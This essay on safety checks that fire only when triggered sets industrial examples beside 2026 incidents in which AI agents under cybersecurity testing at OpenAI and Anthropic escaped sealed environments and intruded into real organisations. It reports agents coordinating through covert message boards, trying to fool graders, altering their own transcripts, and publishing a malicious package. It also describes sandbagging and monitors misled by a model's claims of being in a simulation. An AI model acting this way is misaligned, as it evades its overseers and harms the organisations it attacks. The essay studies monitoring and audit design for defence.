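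Those findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to hide what it was doing, so they don't show that Astra sandbags on its own. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. But the findings give developers reason to doubt that a monitor reading Astra's reasoning would detect it holding back in a capability test and flag it for a closer look.

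A low threshold still has some value here, because it forces a model to hide more of its ability. If the threshold is close to the previous model's score, a more capable successor can stay below it only by appearing to have improved little or got worse. That would be odd after more training, and staff could treat it as a reason to investigate. This works only if unexpectedly low scores, as well as high ones, trigger further checks, unlike the low alarms at THORP.

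SecureBio's work on ChatGPT agent shows how testers can notice such a drop. SecureBio included control questions that leading models always answered correctly and hard ones that o3 usually got wrong. During two of the tests, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. SecureBio reported the apparent change in the product along with the scores, which gave readers a reason not to conclude that the model was weaker. There was no sign of sandbagging, but the same comparison could help expose it, unless a model answered the control questions correctly and failed only the hard ones, where testers expect failure.

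METR found Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had picked up similar incidents inside the company and OpenAI had shared them. If a future model showed much less of this behaviour, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that outside testers can't tell whether this has happened from the usual pre-release tests. To find out, they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

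## The 2026 AI evaluation breaches: what set off the reviews that found them

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to run in sealed environments with no internet access. OpenAI had several warnings over nearly eight weeks before it understood what had happened. Anthropic's staff had noticed nothing, and looked for breaches only after OpenAI's announcement.

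### OpenAI's warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task) had its own isolated environment, but all of them could download software from a shared internal store. Agents used the store to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July, some agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

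The table shows what staff had to go on at each point, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **About 26 May** | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | None that OpenAI reports |
| **27 June** | A security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which respond | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
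| **5 July** | An alert followed the collapse of the software store under the agents' traffic | Staff found that agents had taken control of the store, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| **19 July** | A security tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
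| **20 July** | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |

The alert on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the intrusion. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, responders correctly worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the run continued.

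The on-call staff had some excuse, because a hacking test is bound to set off security alarms and a port sweep is an ordinary step in hacking. A responder who saw a sweep during ExploitGym had a ready explanation, much as THORP's supervisors had for their low alarms. But using the store to get around the network's limits wasn't part of the test, and by then the responders knew about that too.

On 5 July staff went much further, taking the store offline, revoking the agents' credentials and reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet again. Later that day they set up a new message board, this time by writing their messages into folder names. Staff had repaired the damage and closed the known routes, but had not addressed the agents' tendency to look for new ones.

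One reason may be that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't have the information. OpenAI says that in early July they didn't know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. The June responders had already identified the board. Similarly, the THORP plant received a fax reporting a sample with a high uranium content, but the result was not passed on.

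The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert on 19 July, which different agents set off by attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff found the connection to the Hugging Face attack while investigating the later one. If those agents hadn't attacked OpenAI, it would have had no internal alarm. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack to OpenAI, because its own investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

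### Safeguards that were off by design

OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, so they couldn't stop the agents. The classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests would have blocked much of ExploitGym, so the score would have been a poor measure of what the model could do. The agents also ran without the standard instructions to stay within bounds, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they run.

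OpenAI had less reason to leave the agents' reasoning unread. A monitor that reads a transcript and alerts staff doesn't interfere with the task, so it wouldn't have lowered scores. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, but it had concentrated them on the models its employees used for coding. It monitored training and evaluation much less, relying there on the sealed environment and on security tools that watched the network.

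The agents' reasoning would have been very informative. OpenAI found that the models wrote quite openly about trying to deceive the automatic graders. One agent that discovered the message board exclaimed in its reasoning that it had found other agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI has since extended these monitors to reinforcement learning (training by reward) and to evaluations of its frontier models. It aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

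### METR's outside view

METR's investigation was the main independent check on OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was a lesser motive.

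The investigators also found that agents had tampered with their own transcripts, having worked out how to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found small-scale alterations of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a second record that the agents couldn't reach, but METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. Reviewers who rely on transcripts therefore need to know which record they are reading.

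METR's report deals mostly with 7 to 13 July and doesn't cover OpenAI's own investigation process, so it doesn't confirm the timeline of warnings. OpenAI is the only source for what its staff saw in May and June and why they let the run continue. It had little to gain by inventing a story in which its staff missed three warnings, but it could have left things out.

There was also far more material than three people could read. METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Its datasets left out a small fraction of the relevant activity.

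### Anthropic's search through 141,006 runs

OpenAI published its first account on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which a model had reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 evaluation runs. Six of them had led to intrusions into three organisations' systems, and four of those six had affected the same organisation.

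The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its account, it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

All six runs were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. A company called Irregular had built the practice systems. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open without either company knowing.

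The transcripts contained plenty of evidence. In all four runs against the same organisation, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. In another run, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code, after noting that doing so on the real internet would be a real attack. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour, which protected other users, but Anthropic learned of the package only from its July review.

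Anthropic lists several things that would have helped to reveal the problem sooner:

- checking every possible route to the internet before the evaluations began
- monitoring the evaluation logs in real time
- reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards

The first is a proof test of the sealed environment, and its value would have depended on which routes out it covered. In the four runs against one organisation, the test machine had a direct connection, so trying to open any outside website should have exposed the fault. The model that published the package got out with credentials it had found during the task, a route that a simple connection test could have missed.

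Real-time monitoring would have given staff much more warning in some runs than in others. By the action count in Anthropic's later analysis, the model that published the package reached the internet at about action 30 and published at about action 1,400, so someone alerted when it reached the internet would have had plenty of time to end the run. In the run against the other company that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company at about action 1,816 and was downloading its users' email addresses some 25 actions later. An alert when the model found the company would probably have been too late unless it stopped the run automatically.

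Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company admits that its earlier work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners, and that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

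Anthropic doesn't give the size of the sample. A random 10% of all runs would have had roughly an even chance of including at least one run with a breach, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the breach.

### The incident that the first review missed

In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR, which was preparing to investigate the three incidents. Staff noticed that the July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. They scanned these runs and found a fourth incident. It had happened in January, three months before any of the others, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September.

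Anthropic says the July review relied on an "agentic search", in which AI agents searched the transcripts, because there were so many of them and the company wanted to disclose quickly. The company's wording suggests that the search never picked out the January transcripts, rather than that someone read them and wrongly cleared them.

This kind of mistake was easy to make. The review was meant to cover runs in which a model could have reached the internet, but the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which environments were connected. Anyone who chose transcripts based on their beliefs about the environments could have repeated that error.

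The January run contained another warning sign that nobody saw. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, identified the task as impossible and tried to abort it. The abort command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. Unable to stop, the model looked for other ways to finish and broke into someone else's system. It tried to quit seven more times later in the run. If the abort command had worked, the run would have ended before the break-in. Even a simple alert for repeated attempts to quit might have prompted someone to check the run.

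Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July, including transcripts from training, non-cyber evaluations and other sources. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

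The second stage is a conditional check, since Claude reviewed only the 2% that the first stage passed on. But the first stage looks like a sensible filter. A model can hardly break into an outside system without some kind of address appearing in the transcript, and the filter was lenient enough to pass on millions of harmless cases.

The search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence of its sensitivity. A search that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The four also came from environments built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search, so incidents of a different kind could be harder to find.

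The longer investigation changed Anthropic's view of the first three incidents too. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned models, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it said it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that they were reckless.

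### Monitors tested after the event

Both companies have tested newer monitors on these incidents. OpenAI claims that if its current chain-of-thought monitor had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible. The first break-in at Hugging Face came about two and a half days after agents started the new message board, and METR found that more than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of its first message. If the monitor had even an independent 5% chance of flagging each of those agents, it would have had about a 92% chance of raising at least one alarm.

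But this test is weak evidence of how well the monitor will do next time. OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident it had already studied in detail, and its staff knew what the warning signs looked like. OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve its retrospective searches for this type of behaviour. If the same work also improved the monitor, then the monitor was partly tested on material used to develop it. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers didn't know about.

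This case was also easy to detect because it involved many agents. Each of Anthropic's runs involved only one, so a monitor with a 5% chance of flagging an agent would have missed such a run 19 times out of 20.

OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor. METR reports that the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly paged staff for one in every 1,000 agents, 20,000 agents would produce 20 false pages, and staff might have started to assume that a real page was false too.

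Responders also have to act on an alert. On 27 June they had an alert and a correct explanation, but let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed the rule, which may matter as much as the monitor does. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Under that rule they should have stopped the June run, because the alert was real.

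Anthropic published a more mixed set of results from its own tests:

| Type of monitor | Result on the first three incidents |
|---|---|
| **New monitors that block actions live** | Catch these behaviours reliably |
| **Cyber classifiers from a released model** | Would have blocked all three |
| **Classifiers that block dangerous actions in coding products** | Would have blocked two of the three |
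| **New monitors that read the reasoning afterwards** | Would have missed the malicious package but caught the others |

The last result is directly relevant to OpenAI's claim because it concerns a similar monitor. The model that published the package kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. OpenAI's monitor reads the agents' actions as well as their reasoning, which may help, but Anthropic's result shows that a new monitor can miss even an incident its designers know about.

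### Was Anthropic's review proactive?

Anthropic calls its July search a "proactive review". It was proactive in the sense that no victim had complained and no alarm had pointed to Anthropic's models. The company stopped its tests on the first day, told the victims it could reach, and published the results within nine days of OpenAI's announcement. It urged other laboratories to do the same. When it later found that the search had missed an incident, it said so and ran a far larger search.

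*Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, says that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and a number of other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it. Outsiders can learn only from incidents that somebody makes public, and Anthropic's entire review followed from one that OpenAI did publish.

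That dependence is also the problem with the word "proactive". Anthropic says in the same announcement that it began its review in response to OpenAI's incident. By then, the first three intrusions had gone undetected for up to about three months, and the January one for six. If OpenAI had missed its own breach for another month, or said nothing about it, Anthropic might well have remained unaware of the intrusions.

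### Which of these were gated checks?

The breaches differ in how closely they match the acid works and its stuck gauge.

| Case | What went wrong | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's full review of its transcripts** | It waited for news from another company | Gated, in effect |
| **Live monitoring of most of Anthropic's outside evaluations** | It didn't exist | Never installed |
| **OpenAI's reasoning monitors** | They concentrated on internal coding | Never installed where needed |
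| **OpenAI's production safeguards** | OpenAI turned them off to measure ability | Switched off on purpose |
| **OpenAI's signals in May and June** | Staff saw them and let the work continue | Alarm discounted |
| **OpenAI's alert on 5 July** | Staff fixed the store and restarted the tests | Alarm acted on too narrowly |

Anthropic's review is the closest match to conditional monitoring. The sealed environment was the primary safeguard, and it had failed silently. A full check of the transcripts could find the intrusions within a day, but Anthropic had no plan to read them all until OpenAI's news gave it a reason to. The analogy is still loose because no written rule made the review wait, though the effect on the victims was the same as if one had.

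The production safeguards resemble the aviation warnings, which work only when an enabling signal is on. On Spanair 5022 that signal was probably wrong, and nobody knew that the take-off warning wasn't working. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, knew which safeguards were off and had a good reason for it, but they trusted the sealed environment too much and so put little in place of those safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of case on 4 August. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, but the testers had deliberately given it internet access. A better check of the environment would therefore have found nothing wrong.

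The distinction matters most for OpenAI in June. The alarm had sounded and the second check had run, so removing a gate wouldn't have helped. Responders had investigated, found the cause and understood much of it. The failure was the subsequent decision to let the run continue, and a second monitor would have reported the same thing to the people who had already made that decision.

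## Designs that keep the hazard under watch, and what they cost

An operator can reduce the risk from a silent failure of the first instrument by running the second check without waiting for a trigger, or by finding ways to notice the failure sooner. Each method has blind spots, and several create false alarms or new faults.

### Running the second check anyway

The simplest remedy is to run the second check continuously or on a fixed schedule. Weekly samples from the acid tank would work even if the float was stuck or staff had stopped believing the alarm. They wouldn't help with a leak that ruined the tank in three days, or if the sampler kept coming back empty, as THORP's did.

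The International Atomic Energy Agency's *On-line Monitoring for Improving Performance of Nuclear Power Plants* (2008) describes the drawbacks of a heavy testing schedule at nuclear power stations. The routine test, done every one to three months, doesn't cover the sensor. Technicians disconnect it and feed an artificial signal into the electronics, even though the sensor is the part most likely to cause trouble because it sits in the harshest conditions.

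Testing also makes an accidental shutdown more likely. Many reactors shut down when two of three channels show a dangerous reading. A channel under test counts as one of the two, so a false signal from either of the others will shut down the reactor. If each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false signal during the test, the chance of a needless shutdown rises from about 3 in 100 million to about 2 in 10,000.

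Technicians can also cause failures by calibrating an instrument wrongly or forgetting to put it back into service. The IAEA reports that this kind of human error is one of the most common causes of failure. Most calibrations are also unnecessary, since fewer than 10% of pressure transmitters drift out of tolerance between refuellings.

### Comparing instruments that should agree

The IAEA's guide is mainly about a less intrusive method called *on-line monitoring*, which checks instruments without disconnecting them. A computer takes readings from several instruments that measure the same thing, estimates the true value, and tracks how far each instrument's reading differs from that estimate.

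Suppose the acid works has three gauges, all reading 2.00 metres, and a computer reports any gauge that differs from their average by more than 5 cm. If one gauge drifts down to 1.90 metres, the average falls to about 1.97 metres. The drifting gauge is then almost 7 cm below the average, so the computer reports it. In an example from the IAEA, a pressure transmitter drifted by about 1.5% over three months, and the software reported a fault when the drift was only about 0.35% of the instrument's range.

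If all three gauges drift down by 10 cm together, each still matches the average and the computer reports nothing. Shared drift seems uncommon, but in the late 1980s the nuclear industry discovered that certain models and batches of pressure transmitters were losing oil. If a station had several transmitters from one bad batch, they could all have degraded in the same way. The IAEA advises stations to check that a type of sensor has no systematic drift before they calibrate it less often.

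Comparison can also miss a fault that appears only at high readings. Three gauges that agree at 2 metres may not all be able to read as high as an alarm level of 3 metres. The IAEA treats this as the weak point in the safety argument, because manual calibration is the usual way to find such a fault. Comparing the instruments during start-up and shutdown helps, because the readings then cover more of each instrument's range.

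These gaps matter because the IAEA aims to have instruments calibrated only when monitoring shows that they need it. Calibration would then become a conditional check. If a software error made a failing sensor look healthy, technicians would have no reason to calibrate it. The IAEA acknowledges this danger.

In 2000 the NRC accepted the idea but kept part of the schedule. A station with four matching channels could calibrate one at each refuelling instead of all four, as long as it calibrated every channel at least once in eight years. This would save up to three-quarters of the calibration work. It should also expose shared drift at the next refuelling, because technicians test that one channel against a known input instead of against the other channels.

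### Treating silence as a fault

A broken instrument often sends a reading that makes no sense or never changes, and designers can make such readings raise an alarm. Many industrial sensors send a current of 4 milliamps for the bottom of their range and 20 for the top. If the wire is cut, the current drops to zero, which can't be a real measurement. THORP kept acid in its sump for a similar reason, but staff came to tolerate the low-level alarm that resulted.

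A frozen reading is harder to spot because the value may look normal, as it did at Buncefield. But a working sensor rarely sends exactly the same value for long, because the liquid and the electronics fluctuate slightly. The IAEA describes a statistical test that reports a fault when these fluctuations shrink, even if the reading stays within its normal range.

Suppose the acid gauge normally fluctuates around the expected level with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and the computer tests whether the standard deviation has fallen to 0.5 mm. A reading exactly at the expected level is four times as likely if the fluctuations have shrunk, so each such reading multiplies the likelihood ratio for a fault by four. If the works accepts a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 0.1% chance of missing the fault, the computer needs a likelihood ratio of 999 to 1. Five such readings are enough, because 4⁵ is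 1,024.

This assumes the readings are independent. In a still tank, readings a second apart may be almost identical even when the gauge works, so the computer would have to space them out to avoid false alarms. The test also can't detect a gauge that fluctuates normally around the wrong level.

Software can undo the benefit by discarding bad data. The IAEA points out that screening out data errors, such as impossible zeros, can remove most of the false faults they cause. That is sensible when the data are used only to decide whether to recalibrate. But if a safety monitor discards a bad value without reporting it, a revealed failure becomes an unrevealed one. Developers testing AI models could avoid the same problem by flagging any run in which the transcript is incomplete or the monitor crashed, instead of counting it as clean.

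### Measuring the hazard another way

Copies of an instrument can share the same weakness, so a check that uses different evidence may be more useful than another copy. THORP's nuclear material accounts exposed the leak because they didn't depend on the sump gauge. Nuclear power stations also compare their neutron detectors, which measure a reactor's power by its radiation, with a calculation based on heat.

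Some systems go further and compare each reading with the prediction of a model of the plant's physics. According to the IAEA, this can work even where a plant has only one instrument for a quantity. These models are costly to build and need adapting to each plant.

The same idea can help with AI monitors. When Anthropic replayed its first three incidents, the monitor that missed the malicious package flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in that run. It flagged about 50% when it saw only the users' messages, tool calls and results, without the model's misleading reasoning.

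Removing the reasoning isn't always better, though. In the run by an internal research model, the monitor flagged the incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. The monitor found nothing to flag in the tool calls or results, and Anthropic suggests that the harm may be hard to detect from the rest of that transcript. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, which would take roughly twice the computing power. Three incidents are too few to show how much this would help, and its value also depends on how often each version flags harmless runs.

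Even a copy of the same model can serve as a partly separate check. Anthropic showed the tool results from the package incident, one at a time, to other copies of Mythos 5. Without the earlier transcript, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. They presumably still share any blind spots that come from the model's training.

### Planting known hazards

Real bombs are so rare in airport luggage that ordinary records show very little about how many a screener would miss. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the images of about 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was one of the inserted images. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag.

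The airport knows how many threats it planted, so it can calculate what share of them each screener catches. Planting threats also gives screeners practice and feedback, which matters because people are worse at spotting things they rarely see.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, so the scores help distinguish better screeners from worse ones.

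Planted images are a less reliable measure of how many real threats a screener would find. Screeners detected 79% of the items in the covert tests but did better on planted images, where their average score rose to around 90% over the four years. Some of that rise may reflect real improvement, but screeners might also have come to recognise the images.

Some planted images also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images from a large European airport. About one image in six looked wrong, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the laptop and belt beside it. Screeners found these badly aligned threats more easily. Without these images, the researchers estimate, the airport's miss rate on planted images would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The effect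 is small, so if other airports are similar, poor alignment explains only a little of the gap between planted and covert results.

The airport also needs many planted images to judge each screener. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener are enough for a first indication, as long as the images aren't too easy. With that many, about 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Raising this to 90%, which is better for decisions about someone's job, would have taken an average of 481 images per screener in six months. Good screeners became harder to tell apart as scores rose, and by the last six months the number needed was 728, more than any screener had seen.

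Covert tests are still necessary because they can check bag searches and pat-downs as well as the X-ray stage. They also remind screeners that threats can be real. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who only sees planted threats may assume a bag is safe when the software reports that it planted nothing.

Anthropic's replays are similar, because the company knew the transcripts were bad and counted how often its monitors flagged them. But it ran the replays outside its normal work, so they tested the software and not the people who would receive an alert. A full test would need to include those people, because OpenAI's responders let a run continue in June after a correct alert. A developer could run such a test by mixing bad transcripts into the ordinary stream, with a way to tell staff about the test before they shut anything down.

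Simulations could supply many more bad transcripts. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of a simulated hacking exercise. But in every harmful run Anthropic reviewed, the model had in some way treated the situation as fake, which it was. A monitor might pick up the same clues and correctly decide that nobody was in danger, so a failure to flag the run would be hard to interpret. Transcripts of real incidents avoid this problem, but very few exist.

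### Auditing rare events

Planted hazards test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. A random audit can find the others, but it needs a very large sample when hazards are rare. If *k* runs contain a breach and reviewers read a random share *f* of all runs, the chance that they read at least one of the *k* is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Anthropic, for example, found breaches in six of 141,006 runs. The table compares that count with other possible numbers of bad runs.

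| Runs with a breach | Chance that a 1% sample includes one | Chance that a 10% sample includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| **6** | 6% | 47% | 39% |
| **30** | 26% | 96% | about 10% |
| **300** | 95% | almost 100% | 1% |

For six bad runs, a 39% sample is about 55,000 transcripts. Even that sample would include a run from each of the three incidents only about 13% of the time, because four of the six runs belonged to one incident.

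Reviewing 55,000 transcripts at half an hour each would take one person almost 16 years of full-time work. Half an hour would be quick, because Anthropic reports that the runs with breaches each lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Software can screen every run instead. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs, reviewers would spend roughly 700 hours reading about 1,410 false alarms. They could then audit a random sample of the runs it passed to estimate how many breaches it missed. But breaches are so rare that an audit that found none would rule out only a large number of misses, and the software could still have missed a few.

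An audit is much more useful for finding a common fault that makes breaches possible. Suppose 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had an open internet connection. Reviewers who checked about 420 runs at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one with an open connection, even if the model had not yet used it to break into anything.

Reviewers can improve an audit by concentrating on cases that the screen almost flagged. Suppose the screen has passed 100,000 runs, of which 10 contain a breach, and eight of those breaches are among the 5,000 runs with the most suspicious scores. A purely random audit of 1,000 runs would find a breach about one time in ten. If reviewers instead took 900 of their 1,000 runs from the suspicious group, they would find 1.4 breaches on average. They would have read 18% of that group, so they would count each breach found there as about 5.6 when estimating the total.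 This works only if runs with breaches tend to get more suspicious scores. If a model falsely claims that it is in a simulation and the monitor's score reflects that claim, a dangerous run may be rated very safe.

### How many alarms people can handle

All these methods add alarms, and people can respond to only so many. According to the limits usually quoted from EEMUA 191, a widely used industrial guide to alarm systems, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for an operator in normal conditions, and more than one a minute is unacceptable. After a major upset, an operator should be able to manage about ten alarms in the first ten minutes, but more than 100 would be far too many.

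An allowance of one alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. If a plant compared 3,000 instruments and each gave one false disagreement a month, operators would get 100 extra alarms a day, more than two-thirds of that allowance. The plant could send these alarms to maintenance staff instead, since a drifting gauge rarely needs a response within minutes. It could also raise an alarm only after repeated disagreements. The IAEA describes systems that declare a failure only after several alerts in a short period, because occasional alerts occur even when everything works.

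Having to watch for long periods is another drawback. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, to keep their performance from declining. It also notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over time, so 20 minutes may not be the best limit. Someone reading AI transcripts all day might also become less careful, but we can't infer how quickly from the airport rule.

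Adjusting a monitor to raise fewer alarms can make it miss more hazards. Anthropic found that its cybersecurity classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three incidents it tested, including many turns before the model reached the internet. Flagging at that rate would stop an authorised hacking test almost at once.

Anthropic also tried a classifier from its coding products. The classifier had been told not to block the intended parts of a hacking exercise. It would have denied 66% of the model's actions in the package incident and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the incident with the internal research model. Anthropic thinks that last run may have looked too much like an ordinary exercise. The instruction that prevented false alarms may also have caused the classifier to miss a real attack.

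### A break-even rule

An operator should remove the gate when

(chance of a missed hazard) × (harm it would cause) > (cost of the extra checks)

The left side should include only harm that the extra checks would prevent, and the right side should include staff time, false alarms and damage from testing.

Suppose the acid tank leaks once in ten years on average and the gauge misses 20% of leaks. The works can expect 0.02 missed leaks a year. If each one causes £2 million of damage, the expected loss is £40,000 a year. Each sample costs £150. One in 200 clean samples wrongly shows water, and staff then empty the tank, which costs £10,000. The table compares four schedules, with invented figures for how much of the damage each would prevent.

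| Sampling schedule | Damage prevented | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Net yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monthly** | 60% | £24,000 | £2,400 | £21,600 |
| **Weekly** | 90% | £36,000 | £10,400 | £25,600 |
| **Daily** | 97% | £38,800 | £73,000 | −£34,200 |
| **Every shift** | 98% | £39,200 | £219,000 | −£179,800 |

Weekly sampling is the best of the four options. Going from monthly to weekly prevents another £12,000 of damage and costs an extra £8,000. Going from weekly to daily would prevent only £2,800 more and cost another £62,600.

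The works probably doesn't know that its gauge misses 20% of leaks, because a gated check hides that figure. But it can calculate the miss rate at which weekly sampling would pay for itself, which is about 6% if the other numbers stay the same. It then has to decide whether it is confident that the gauge misses fewer than 6% of leaks, which is much easier than estimating the exact share.

With yearly proof tests, the electronic gauge was silently dead about 1.75% of the time, or 4.9% if the tests missed a fifth of its hidden faults. If it missed leaks only while dead, weekly sampling wouldn't quite pay for itself in either case. Monthly sampling breaks even when the gauge is dead 2% of the time, so it would be worthwhile with the incomplete tests but not with perfect ones. If the gauge also missed slow leaks while working, the case for weekly sampling would be stronger.

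The works should also count harm to its neighbours, even if it would never have to pay for that harm. If the £2 million covers only the tank and the lost acid, and a spill would cause another £8 million of damage off site, the expected loss rises to £200,000 a year. Daily sampling would then prevent £194,000 of that loss for £73,000. Weekly sampling would still have the larger net benefit, but only by about £49,000 a year. The works might reasonably choose daily sampling anyway if a spill could kill someone.
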